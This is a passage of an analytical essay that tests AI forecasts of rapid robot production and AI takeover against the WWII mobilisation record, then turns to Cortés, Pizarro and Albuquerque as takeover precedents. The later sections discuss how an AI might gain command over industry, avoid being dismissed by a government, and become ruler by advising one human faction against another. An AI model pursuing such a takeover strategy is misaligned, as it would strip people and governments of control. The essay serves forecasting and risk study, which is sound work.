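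*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, by Budraß, Scherner and Streb, tests this story using annual audits of seven firms that represented about half of Germany's aircraft producers. These records are valuable because the auditors worked from each company's own accounts, whereas Speer's ministry had an interest in making its national statistics look good.

The audits suggest that the important changes came before the war. In 1937 the government replaced cost-plus contracts for aircraft with fixed prices, which let companies keep what they saved by becoming more efficient. In 1938 it told companies to concentrate on a few types of aircraft. Output then rose as workers gained experience and the firms added labour and equipment. A later article, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010), found that aircraft production grew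 much more continuously than either of the older explanations implied, and that investment in new capacity had begun before the war.

Speer also gained control of aircraft production too late to deserve much of the credit for it. He did have authority over tanks and ammunition from 1942, and audits of aircraft companies can't show how much he improved tank and ammunition production. But a minister who takes over just as several years of investment are starting to pay off will seem highly effective, whatever his ability.

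## How do AI forecasters use the wartime record?

In his version of the argument, Carl Shulman expects that once AIs can do the work of the best researchers and managers, data centres will hold the equivalent of hundreds of millions of skilled workers, but robots will still be scarce. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the first half of their 2023 interview, Shulman says that the world makes only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and that the industry has tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year and takes in over $2 trillion. An obvious way to get more robots would be to convert car factories to make them. Shulman's precedent is the American conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War, which took several years under human managers.

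Shulman says that car factories could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they kept producing the same weight of machines. His arithmetic is right, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh about as much as 1.1 billion robots at 80 kilograms each.

People would do most of the physical work at first. Shulman guesses that hand movements make up about 10% of the work in the economy, because office workers hardly use their hands and even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. If AIs took over the deciding, a rich country would have about ten times as many hands available. An untrained worker could wear a headset and a smartphone, and an AI would watch through the camera and explain each movement. This is the strongest part of the argument, because training did slow the wartime factories. They had to teach hundreds of thousands of people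 who had never built an aircraft, and expert guidance at every bench would surely have helped.

Shulman thinks that within a year the robots could be doing more physical work than all humans, and that they could then build more factories and robots with little human help. He supports that later stage with a cost calculation rather than evidence from the war.

### Where does a billion robots a year come from?

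In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explored the same idea in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He started from production of 90 million cars a year and assumed that a factory switching from cars to robots would produce only half as much by weight.

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = 1.7 billion robots

1.7 billion × 50% = about 840 million robots

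Todd rounds this to a billion a year and suggests the industry could reach it in under five years. The weights give only the size of the industry, so the five-year estimate seems to come from the war, which Todd covers in a single sentence about car companies switching to planes and tanks "in a matter of years".

Todd argues that demand for a billion robots would depend on their cost. When Todd wrote, humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each, and the world made perhaps 10,000 a year. If costs fell by 20% with every doubling of production, as they have for solar panels, a thousandfold increase would bring the price down to about $10,000. A robot at that price, working around the clock for three years, would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might double that, and electricity would add about 3 cents. The AI itself might cost $10 an hour to run at first, but Todd expected that to become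 negligible within six years. At less than a dollar an hour, robots would be in high demand, so companies would have a strong reason to convert the car plants. This assumes robots that can replace people in physical jobs, which Todd says today's robots can't do.

Todd acknowledges that some component, such as a particular sensor, might run short. Car plants might also be unsuitable, in which case growth from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if production doubled every year. Todd invited people who know about manufacturing to correct the estimate, and one reader replied that the factory itself is very rarely the bottleneck, because a big car plant depends on layers of suppliers spread across a region. The reader added that robots have far more precise moving parts than cars and need careful calibration, and guessed that scaling up would take 20 years.

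In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot of floor, compared with about 0.1 cars for a car factory. On those figures, a converted plant would make slightly fewer robots than it had made cars, whereas Todd's sum gives more than nine robots for every car. Converting the entire car industry would yield about 80 million robots a year. The robot figure comes from one young factory's production target, which Denain and Rivière cut by 40%, so a mature factory might do much better. Even so, weight is clearly a poor guide to how much work a machine takes to build.

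Denain and Rivière also found that the scarce component is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase in output plausible if demand jumped. That would still support only 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, regardless of how many car plants were available to build them.

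### Ten times a year for five years

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, estimated how fast robot production could grow in a comment on Todd's post. He first imagined a world without superintelligence in which everyone had decided that humanoid robots were the key to winning a war. After a quick look at the data, he thought that combat aircraft production had grown about tenfold in one or two years early in World War II and then roughly doubled each year. He therefore expected robot production to grow about tenfold a year "for a couple years", and asked whether that meant going from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years.

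Two years of tenfold annual growth would take production from 10,000 to 1 million, and three more years of doubling would take it to 8 million. To reach a billion, the tenfold growth would have to continue for all five years.

The full aircraft record supports Kokotajlo's forecast even less. American aircraft output rose 64-fold by weight from 1939 to 1944, doubling every ten months on average. The same growth would take robot production from 10,000 to 640,000 a year, about 1/1,600 of the billion he forecasts. To reach a billion, production would have to grow 100,000-fold, doubling every three and a half months.

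Aircraft were not the fastest-growing wartime product. The table compares several products and shows how long each would have taken to grow 100,000-fold at its average pace. The growth rates for fighters, tanks and rubber come from Denain and Rivière.

| | Growth per year | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft by weight, 1939–44 | 2.3 times | 14 years |
| US fighter planes | 2.8 times | 11 years |
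| US tanks | 4.5 times | 8 years |
| US synthetic rubber | 4.7 times | 7½ years |
| Robots in Kokotajlo's human-run effort | 10 times | 5 years |

Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years sounded like a lot, and conceded that the wartime factories hadn't quite managed it. That understates the gap, since none of these industries averaged even half that rate. Todd still thought the two of them roughly agreed about the human-run case, because a robot that cheap to run would be enormously profitable, but added that wartime incentives and coordination were probably stronger.

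The comparison is less damning than it looks because the robot industry starts so small. Ten thousand robots weigh about as much as 530 cars, and an industry that size can multiply many times by opening one full-scale factory. American tank output grew from 331 in 1940 to about 25,000 in 1942, or nearly ninefold a year, mostly because the country had made hardly any tanks before. A billion robots would also weigh less than the cars the world now makes in a year, so the forecast doesn't require an impossible quantity of metal. A huge multiple can simply mean that a new industry is taking over an old one's capacity.

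But a small starting base helps only with the early years. Tank production grew by a fifth in 1943, when the Army already had more tanks than it wanted. If it had grown tenfold every year from 1940, America would have made 33 million tanks in 1945. In the robot forecast, production has to go from 100 million to a billion in the fifth year. By Todd's arithmetic, companies would have to convert nine-tenths of the necessary car plants in that year. The forecast for that year therefore depends on how quickly a very large industry can change over.

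Another reader objected that people would still want cars. Todd answered that half the car plants could make half a billion robots, and that the estimate was meant to be right only to within a factor of ten or so. That is a fair defence of the total, but it doesn't address the timing.

Kokotajlo then imagined superintelligence in charge, with the government waiving its usual rules. In his scenario, the AI studies decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics. Within a week it produces a plan to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year, and people take six months to carry it out. He guessed that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence arriving, and found it easier to imagine this going faster than slower.

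Kokotajlo's evidence for such a large speed-up is that some companies already move much faster than others. SpaceX seems to get things done about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, although both face the same physics and buy from many of the same suppliers. He argues that a superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of Elon Musk as Musk is of his competitors. The example shows that good managers can work somewhat faster despite bottlenecks. But the managers of 1942 may have left less room for improvement than Blue Origin has, since Ford and General Motors were among the best manufacturers in the world.

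Todd had guessed in the original post that superintelligence could make the process 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. He later found a further fivefold speed-up plausible, but relative to a human effort that Kokotajlo had already assumed would go almost three times faster than the wartime aircraft build-up. Reaching production of a billion robots a year within one year would therefore be about 14 times faster than the actual build-up.

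### From three years to one

*AI 2027*, published a few months later, makes a more modest claim. Its appendix on robot doubling times compares the build-up to wartime conversion, "except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process". A footnote estimates that it would be about five times faster with a million superintelligences in charge, and describes this as a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

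In the scenario, people first convert existing factories to make robots that are better and cheaper than today's. The robots help build more efficient factories, which make more advanced robots. By the end of 2028, the special economic zones are producing a million robots a month. If the zones had to supply themselves, their economy would double in about a year, but they grow faster by buying from the human economy and stripping it for parts.

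The appendix estimates how quickly a car factory produces its own weight in cars, to show that a doubling time of a year is reasonable. Tesla's factory in Shanghai has about 4.5 million square feet of floor. If it weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in about five months. But a car factory mostly assembles parts and materials that other factories have made, and cars can't be used to build a steelworks. The appendix no longer relies on the war when it goes on to plants and insects, which can double in weeks, and describes a hypothetical economy of engineered algae that doubles twice a day.

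A million robots a month is 12 million a year, a little over 1% of Todd's billion and about one-eightieth of what Kokotajlo had guessed for the same point, a year after superintelligence. Rejecting the comment on Todd's post is therefore not enough to refute the scenario.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explained its industrial timetable in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His example is Ford's Willow Run plant, which was making a bomber an hour about three years after the government asked for it. Alexander thinks the plant reached that rate so quickly because it had almost unlimited money and government support, talented people in charge, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories.

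Alexander then argues that a superintelligence would have the same advantages. It would supply the talent itself. Investors would fund it because nobody would turn down a stake in a superintelligence. The government would support it because a country that automated half-heartedly might grow by 25% a year while its rival grew by 50%, and would soon fall too far behind to catch up. Factories would be easy to buy, since OpenAI in 2025 was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. He concludes that if 1940s bureaucrats could do it in three years, superintelligence could do it in one.

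Alexander says twice that he is sceptical of this, but adds that the other forecasters have researched the question carefully and that he has only "vague heuristics" to set against their work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he had already said that some of the team, himself included, expected slower automation, and that readers could treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. His doubts deserve some weight because he worked on the scenario and had good reason to make it sound convincing.

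These forecasts are also less independent than they look. When Todd posted the estimate, he said little in it would be new to anyone who had followed Shulman for years. *AI 2027* links to Shulman's interview when it describes AIs directing workers through smartphones, and Alexander sends readers to Todd for the robot calculations. Four people have made the argument in print, but because they are all developing the same idea, their agreement adds little to Shulman's original case. Their speed-ups, all of which are guesses, range from 2 to 10 times.

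### How many robots are factories making now?

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months. They warn against reading much into that pace, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity rather than work. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000 humanoids that year, while American makers together sold fewer than 500.

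Counts of humanoid robots shipped in 2026 differ a good deal. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of the year. One research firm counted 19,100, while Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported on 4 December that Counterpoint had counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to more than 38,000.

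At the third-quarter pace, the world is shipping about 64,000 humanoid robots a year, six times Todd's starting figure. That is impressive growth for less than two years without a war or superintelligence to drive it, but a billion a year would still be more than 15,000 times the current pace.

Most of these robots also can't yet do what the forecasts require. Vision of Humanity cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that AI-powered robots fail nine in ten everyday tasks. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and has one demonstrating tea ceremonies at a theme park. Shulman thinks manufacturers make few good robot hands partly because nobody has the software to control them, so he would answer that better AI would fix this. He may be right, in which case robots already in use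 could become much more useful almost overnight, but better AI alone wouldn't produce any more of them.

Where robots are made also matters. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that share for the first half of the year. An American government that tried to repeat 1942 would have plenty of car plants, but it would start with very little of the robot industry and would need many parts from China, its rival in the race.

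*AI 2027* has robot production reaching a million a month by the end of 2028. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, so the scenario must mean machines that can do a factory worker's job. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will reach roughly 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and the latest shipments are consistent with that. Going from there to a million a month would be a 60-fold rise in one year. American aircraft makers took five years to grow 64-fold, so the scenario's figure is almost exactly what the wartime record would give at five times the speed. Anyone who finds the figure incredible has to dispute either the fivefold speed-up or the comparison between robots and aircraft.

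Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoid robots people could build without superintelligence, and without robots building robots. In past emergencies, including the war in Ukraine, they found that production growth typically became 1.4 to 2.2 times faster. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, a similar acceleration would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimates were lower when they instead counted factories and reducers. On that basis, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Refitting a Western car plant is faster than building a new one, but it still takes 6 to 10 months, so much of the first year would go on preparing to produce. Three years for people to reach roughly 10 million is not far from Alexander's picture, in which superintelligence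 does in one year what people can do in three. But even if output then quadrupled in each of the next two years, the plausible range would rise only to between 80 and 160 million, far short of a billion.

### Have the forecasters changed their minds?

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*, mostly those of how soon AI will take over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again in August.

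The big change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They reckoned this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

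These forecasts about research and office work support Shulman's starting point, a world with a vast supply of skilled minds and few robots, and imply that it will arrive sooner. But they offer no new reason to think that a car plant could switch to robots five times faster than Ford or General Motors switched to aircraft during the war.

The AI Futures Project's other large scenario, *AI 2040*, has supplements on economic growth, but the group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, so it can't be used as a revised estimate of how fast an uncontrolled build-up would go.

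Shorter AI timelines make the industrial forecast somewhat harder to meet. If humanoid robot production keeps doubling every six months, a superintelligence that arrives a year earlier would have to start its build-up with only a quarter of the robot production and fewer suppliers of reducers.

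## Does the wartime record support a forecast of fast AI takeover?

The forecasters begin with three years, roughly the time Ford needed to get Willow Run making a bomber an hour, and shorten it based on a guess about how much faster a superintelligence would be. But Ford and Roosevelt already had some things that an AI would have to obtain, such as the authority to give orders. On the other hand, the AI would be making robots, which could build more factories, while Ford and Roosevelt were making weapons.

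Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, finds the American mobilisation more useful as an aspiration than as a model, even for an American government preparing for a long war with China. Wanek also had such a war in mind when studying the carmakers. Neither makes any claim about AI, so applying their findings to an AI takeover requires further argument.

### Who could dismiss the planner?

In January 1942, William Knudsen, one of the two heads of the Office of Production Management, was about to describe the office's achievements on CBS radio when Roosevelt announced that the War Production Board would replace the office. Knudsen lost his position. Donald Nelson's power at the new Board also depended on Roosevelt. After Japan surrendered, the Board quickly lifted most of its restrictions on civilian goods.

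Wartime governments redirected economies they already ruled, through officials they could dismiss. Knudsen, for example, couldn't keep his job once the president wanted to replace him. An AI that wanted to take over would have to keep control of the economy even after the president tried to take it back, and wartime production figures don't help us judge whether it could do that.

Defenders can answer that the AI would also get its power from a government. If a frightened government put an AI in charge of its factories, as in *AI 2027*, the AI would have the same laws, courts and tax revenue behind it that Nelson had. The war would then be a reasonable guide to how the factories might convert, but only while the government remained in control. For a takeover, the government would also have to become unable to dismiss the AI.

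Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that a superintelligence with good intentions would also want to automate the economy quickly, to cure cancer sooner. If so, a factory boom as fast as the one in 1942 would be very weak evidence that people were losing control.

### Sacrifice and a known enemy

Americans gave up a lot for the war. According to Hacker, new tax laws raised the number of taxpayers from 3.9 million to 43 million. Families went without new refrigerators and vacuum cleaners, and many people worked longer hours. In 1941 and 1942, more Americans died in industrial accidents than in combat.

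They accepted this because they knew who the enemy was, and even then they accepted it late. On 4 December 1941, newspapers published the Victory Program, a secret estimate of what it would take to defeat Germany, Italy and Japan. Officials had judged the program possible only with a centrally controlled wartime economy. Isolationists in Congress and among the public were furious, and the mobilisation itself was in danger until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few days later.

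An AI might not need an attack like Pearl Harbor to mobilize an economy. In *AI 2027*, fear of China motivates the government and high wages motivate the workers. Wages are probably the better substitute, because people earning three times their old salary to wear a headset don't need an enemy to motivate them.

The fear is more doubtful. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* argues that great powers don't think the way the scenario describes. In the scenario, leaders are jubilant when their side is about to win outright, but the reviewer expects both sides to be scared and to want ways of checking what the other has. The reviewer concedes that the mere belief in a decisive advantage could start an arms race. Governments have blundered into arms races before, so the objection makes this route less likely but doesn't rule it out.

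People would also support an AI-run boom only as long as they thought the AI was working for them. In 1942, patriotism led Americans to support war production against Germany and Japan. If Americans came to suspect that the AI managing their factories was an enemy, the same patriotism would make them stop work.

### The head start

Hacker reports that the War Department had completed 57% of its new plant construction by the time of Pearl Harbor. It had 22 munitions plants under way by the end of 1940. A year later, at least one plant of every essential type was running, including TNT and shell-loading plants.

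Some of the preparation was cheaper. Between the wars, the War Department surveyed about 25,000 factories and identified about 10,000 that could do war work. From the late 1930s it also placed "educational orders", small contracts that paid a company to work out how to mass-produce a weapon. Winchester estimated that one of these orders saved it a year on the M1 rifle.

A superintelligence could do much of this very quickly. It could survey the factories from company records, perhaps in an afternoon, and it might design a production line without needing a practice order. But it would still have to physically build a TNT plant. If it arrived before anybody had built the plants that make robot parts, it would be in the position of an American government that started in December 1941 with none of the 57%.

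The preparation also led the planners to underestimate how long the rest would take. For most of the 1930s they assumed that mobilisation would take 18 months, and Knudsen was still using that figure during the war. Production peaked in autumn 1943, more than three years after the munitions programme of June 1940. The planners had studied the problem for years and could visit the factories, but they were still wrong by a factor of two. Their error is a reason to be wary of any one-year estimate for a machine that nobody has yet mass-produced.

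The country also began with idle workers and half-used factories. The historian Alan Gropman, whose work Hacker draws on, found that the wartime rise in industrial output was similar to the rise during the peacetime recovery of 1921 to 1925. He concluded that wartime production "was no miracle". On this view, part of the wartime growth came from an ordinary recovery from a depression rather than from emergency management.

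An AI might create its own supply of idle workers by taking over most office work. That would put far more people out of work than were unemployed in America in 1940, and many of them would presumably accept factory jobs. But it wouldn't free up factory machinery, such as gear-grinding machines.

### Bombers don't build factories

The wartime analogy may understate what an AI could do, because robots could build more factories, while most war goods were sent overseas and used up in the fighting. A plant that makes 1,000 bombers a year can make another 1,000 the next year. Suppose it makes robots instead, and 1,000 robots can build and staff a second plant within a year. The two plants can then make 2,000 robots the year after, and later 4,000.

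Part of the war economy did build more industrial capacity, though people did the work. Hacker estimates that American investment in new capacity was $25 billion to $27 billion, nearly three-quarters of the value of all tangible capital that manufacturers owned in 1939. The main phase of plant construction ended in summer 1942. When weapons production later levelled off, the government had largely stopped adding plants and no longer wanted more of some weapons, so the levelling-off doesn't show that industry had hit a physical limit.

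Robots would have helped the wartime planners most in 1943, when labour was scarce. They would have helped less in the earlier years, when machine tools and metal ran short, because extra workers speed up an economy only when they have tools and materials to use.

How long the robots last matters too. Someone in the discussion under Todd's post suggested that the first useful robots could be quite poor, needing to be plugged in and wearing out after a year. Such robots would be easier to produce, but their short lives would slow the compounding. If a plant makes 1,000 robots a year and each lasts a year, it will never have more than about 1,000 working, and those robots have to build the second plant before they break.

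America also mass-produced aircraft that engineers had mostly begun designing before June 1940. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* doubts that today's humanoid robots are anywhere close to what is needed, and guesses that getting from a prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. The speaker compares this to Waymo, which has working driverless taxis but still needs years to build enough of them. The wartime timeline starts with a bomber that had already flown, while a timeline for robots may also have to include developing a working prototype, though a superintelligence could presumably shorten the design work.

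### Longer supply chains

In 1938 American factories made 2.5 million cars, while the rest of the world made 1.5 million. The United States and Britain together controlled almost three-quarters of the world's mineral production. America had to scramble for rubber and a few metals, but it could get most of what it needed at home or from friendly countries.

Hacker describes the United States as being in a very different position now. In 2023 China made more than 12 times as much steel as the United States, and about 1.7 times as much primary aluminium as all other countries combined. An official assessment that year found that the American military would probably run short of 69 materials in a national emergency. Building robots would also cause shortages. Todd passed on a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's lithium production.

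Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) makes a more general criticism. It responds to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who imagined self-replicating robot factories covering the Nevada desert. The article argues that the robots would need materials and parts to build the factories, and that greatly increasing production of an advanced machine requires increasing production of every component, which would probably take decades.

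The article is right about components, but that doesn't show the process would take decades. America had to expand production of aluminium, rubber, machine tools and steel at the same time as aircraft, and did so in a few years. The article also argues that anything people must do is slow, citing CERN, the European physics laboratory, which spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. That is an odd example to use against a superintelligence, because planning is the part of the job it would do best.

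An AI should also be good at managing long supply chains. The War Production Board struggled until 1943 to keep track of three metals, while an AI could track millions of parts every day. It would immediately detect a shortage of reducers and could order early or redesign the joint, but someone would still have to make the gears.

China leads in materials and parts, so a Chinese government that put an AI in charge would be closer to America's wartime position than America is today. An AI in America might need Chinese cooperation, which it eventually gets in *AI 2027*.

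Long supply chains are also easier to break. Hacker cites an estimate that 25 well-planned attacks could cripple much of America's capacity to manufacture advanced weapons. American factories were almost out of the enemy's reach in the Second World War, but an AI's factories would be surrounded by the people most likely to want them stopped. Disabling a few suppliers might be enough to halt production.

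### From three years to one

Suppose a hypothetical wartime factory takes 36 months to reach full production, with each stage starting when the last one ends. If a superintelligence cut planning and learning from nine months each to one month each, but concrete set and suppliers delivered no faster than before, the factory would still take 20 months.

| Stage | People in charge | Superintelligence in charge |
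|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | 9 months | 1 month |
| Learning to make the product | 9 months | 1 month |
| Construction | 12 months | 12 months |
| Waiting for tools and materials | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 36 months | 20 months |

The AI plans and learns nine times faster, but this is only half the work, so the whole project is only 1.8 times faster. Even if planning and learning took no time, construction and waiting would still take 18 months. To finish the factory in a year, the AI would also have to cut construction and waiting to 10 months. To match the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027*, it would have to cut them to about 5 months.

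The general rule is:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the time that can't shrink)

So cutting three years to one requires that at most a third of the original time was fixed, and a fivefold speed-up requires that at most a fifth was.

The division into stages is hypothetical, and Willow Run suggests one that would allow a greater speed-up. Ford took 40 months to get from the government's request to its best month of production, and put up the main building in only five of them. If construction of that building were the only stage that couldn't be shortened, the whole project could have gone at most eight times faster. An AI could have helped with most of Ford's work in the other 35 months, but it would still have had to find and house tens of thousands of workers and wait for other people to build aluminium smelters.

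Stages can overlap, which reduces the time saved by shortening one of them. Suppose workers train for nine months while the plant's machine tools take six months to arrive. Cutting the training to one month saves only three months, because production still can't start until the tools arrive.

Better management can shorten the physical stages too. American builders put up a shell-loading plant in nine months on average, while Britain had never built an ordnance plant in less than a year. Manufacturers also cut the time to make a 20-millimetre anti-aircraft gun from 132 hours to 35.

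General ability seems to have carried over well to unfamiliar products. The Army hired Quaker Oats, Procter and Gamble and the paint company Sherwin-Williams to run plants that filled bombs and shells, because it cared more about good management than experience with explosives. Alexander could reasonably cite this as evidence that talent mattered a lot.

In 1946, the economist Raymond Goldsmith compared munitions output in the main countries that fought the Second World War. At full mobilisation, each country's output was roughly proportional to its prewar industrial workforce multiplied by that workforce's productivity. Germany, Britain and America organised production very differently, but this apparently made little difference to their peak output. The comparison doesn't cover how quickly they reached that peak, and every manager was human, so it can't set a limit for a superintelligence.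 It does suggest that the industry a country started with mattered more to its peak output than who ran it.

Kokotajlo thinks this way of counting is too cautious. In the discussion under Todd's post, he replied that about five times human speed should be a lower bound on the speed of a build-up with superintelligence involved at every level. The upper bound would be Yudkowsky's scenario of very fast nanotechnology, or something similarly fast that nobody has thought of, and estimating it would depend more on the laws of physics and biology than on history.

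The argument is right that an AI with the wartime managers' abilities and resources could copy their methods and take at most three years. But this holds only if it starts from the same conditions. If its workers can quit, its parts come from a hostile country and a court can block its orders, it may be slower than Ford despite being much cleverer. The argument also supports only human speed as a lower bound. The factor of five is a separate guess that needs its own evidence, and calling five times human speed a lower bound makes that guess look better supported than it is.

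### The build-ups that people forget

Willow Run is famous because it eventually worked. An estimate of how long such efforts usually take should also account for those that went badly, such as America's aircraft programme in the First World War.

The United States entered World War I in April 1917 with no modern combat aircraft. In July, Congress voted $640 million for aviation, and the Army planned to have more than 20,000 aircraft within about a year. By the armistice in November 1918, American factories had made nearly 12,000, but most were trainers. The only combat aircraft they produced in quantity was the DH-4, a British design, and the American-built version did not fly in combat until August 1918. American squadrons at the front received about 2,700 aircraft, of which fewer than 700 came from American factories. Most of the others were French.

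The Liberty engine, which powered the DH-4, is a good test of what fast design can achieve. Two engineers drew it up in less than a week. Car companies built very few before 1918, but about 13,500 by the armistice. A superintelligence could have saved at most a few days on the initial design, but it might have saved months on the testing, tooling and production that followed.

Western governments have had similar trouble increasing the supply of artillery shells since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American factories were making about 14,000 155-millimetre shells a month at the start of that year. The Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in the summer of 2025 the factories were making about 40,000, and the Army had moved its target to 2026. Production had nearly tripled in a little over three years, whereas American tank production rose sixfold in 1942 alone.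 In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but they had delivered only about half by the deadline.

Shells are much simpler than bombers, and companies already knew how to make them. But the United States had closed its last TNT plant in the 1980s, and manufacturers didn't want to build new lines without long contracts. Hacker (2025) says in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet* that arms transfers to Ukraine and operations in the Red Sea exposed deficiencies in American production. New weapons take much longer. The American acquisition system needs nearly 12 years to deliver a new capability, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging America's 21st Century Defense Industrial Base*.

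Some production drives since 1945 have also succeeded quickly. In 2007 the American defence secretary made mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq the Pentagon's top priority, and monthly production rose from fewer than 100 in the spring to more than 1,000 by the end of the year. But these were heavy trucks made in fairly small numbers, and the manufacturers could use many existing parts.

The two slow cases failed for different reasons. In 1917 America had declared war, funded aircraft production and enlisted the car makers, but it had hardly any aircraft industry and no combat designs of its own. In 2022 it had the designs and the factories, but it was not at war and nobody was going to stop car production to make shells. In the 1940s it had both the authority and the preparation. An AI that persuaded a government to act before any public emergency would be roughly where America was in 2022, while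 one that got full emergency powers just after it learned to build a useful robot would be closer to America in 1917.

Given the slow cases, three years looks more like a good result than a normal one, so anyone who starts from that figure is already assuming that most things will go right.

### How far the record reaches

The war bears on the five steps of the takeover claim very unevenly.

| Step | What the wartime record does | Why |
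|---|---|---|
| One AI gains a large lead in ability | Does not touch it | No wartime case involved a planner far more intelligent than everyone else |
| It obtains command over people, money and plant | Leaves it open | Governments handed out enormous economic powers, but they already ruled and could take the powers back |
| Existing industry turns to its purposes | Supports it, if the AI already has command | Industry changed over in a few years, with public consent, early building and spare capacity; the record does not establish that an AI could do it in one |
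| That industry expands itself | Leaves it open | America built plants and machine tools very quickly, but people did the work and the weapons added nothing to capacity |
| The AI no longer needs human cooperation | Does not touch it | Mobilisation needed millions more workers, and labour became the scarcest resource |

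## Are conquests and occupations better precedents?

Roosevelt's officials already had the right to give orders when they began converting factories, but conquerors had to get other people's officials, soldiers and workers to obey them, as an AI would. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) therefore looked to conquests of the early sixteenth century. He was answering the view, which he had heard from Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and others, that nobody can take over the world without first becoming stronger than the rest of it combined.

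### Three small armies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, meaning to conquer an empire of several million people. He gained allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, and took the emperor hostage. The Spanish governor of Cuba then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, because the expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated this force and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of the capital drove him out, and he lost many of his men. He came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, and the city fell in August 1521, 28 months after he landed.

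Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. The emperor had just won a civil war and let the Spaniards approach because they said they came in peace. They killed his attendants, took him prisoner, and for months gave orders to the empire through him. Later they killed him and ruled through puppet rulers.

The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque aimed to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

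Kokotajlo thinks better weapons were necessary but can't be the whole explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, although they would have known the country far better than he did. He guesses that the invaders' experience also helped. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for decades, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The people they met had never dealt with anything like them, and often misjudged what the invaders would dare to do.

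A few months later, in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as persuading people to obey. A conqueror needs to look like the leader everyone is about to follow, and can start with one small victory. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so the conqueror never has to face all his enemies at once. An AI could do the same by advising one group of humans against another and end up as the real ruler of the winning side. On this view, it needs about as large an advantage over its opponents as Cortés had over his, but not nanobots or the ability to talk anybody into anything.

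### Do the facts hold up?

Kokotajlo wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles, then read three long histories and decided it had been right. Its outline is sound, but some of the details need correcting, and most of the corrections make the conquests look slower or less complete.

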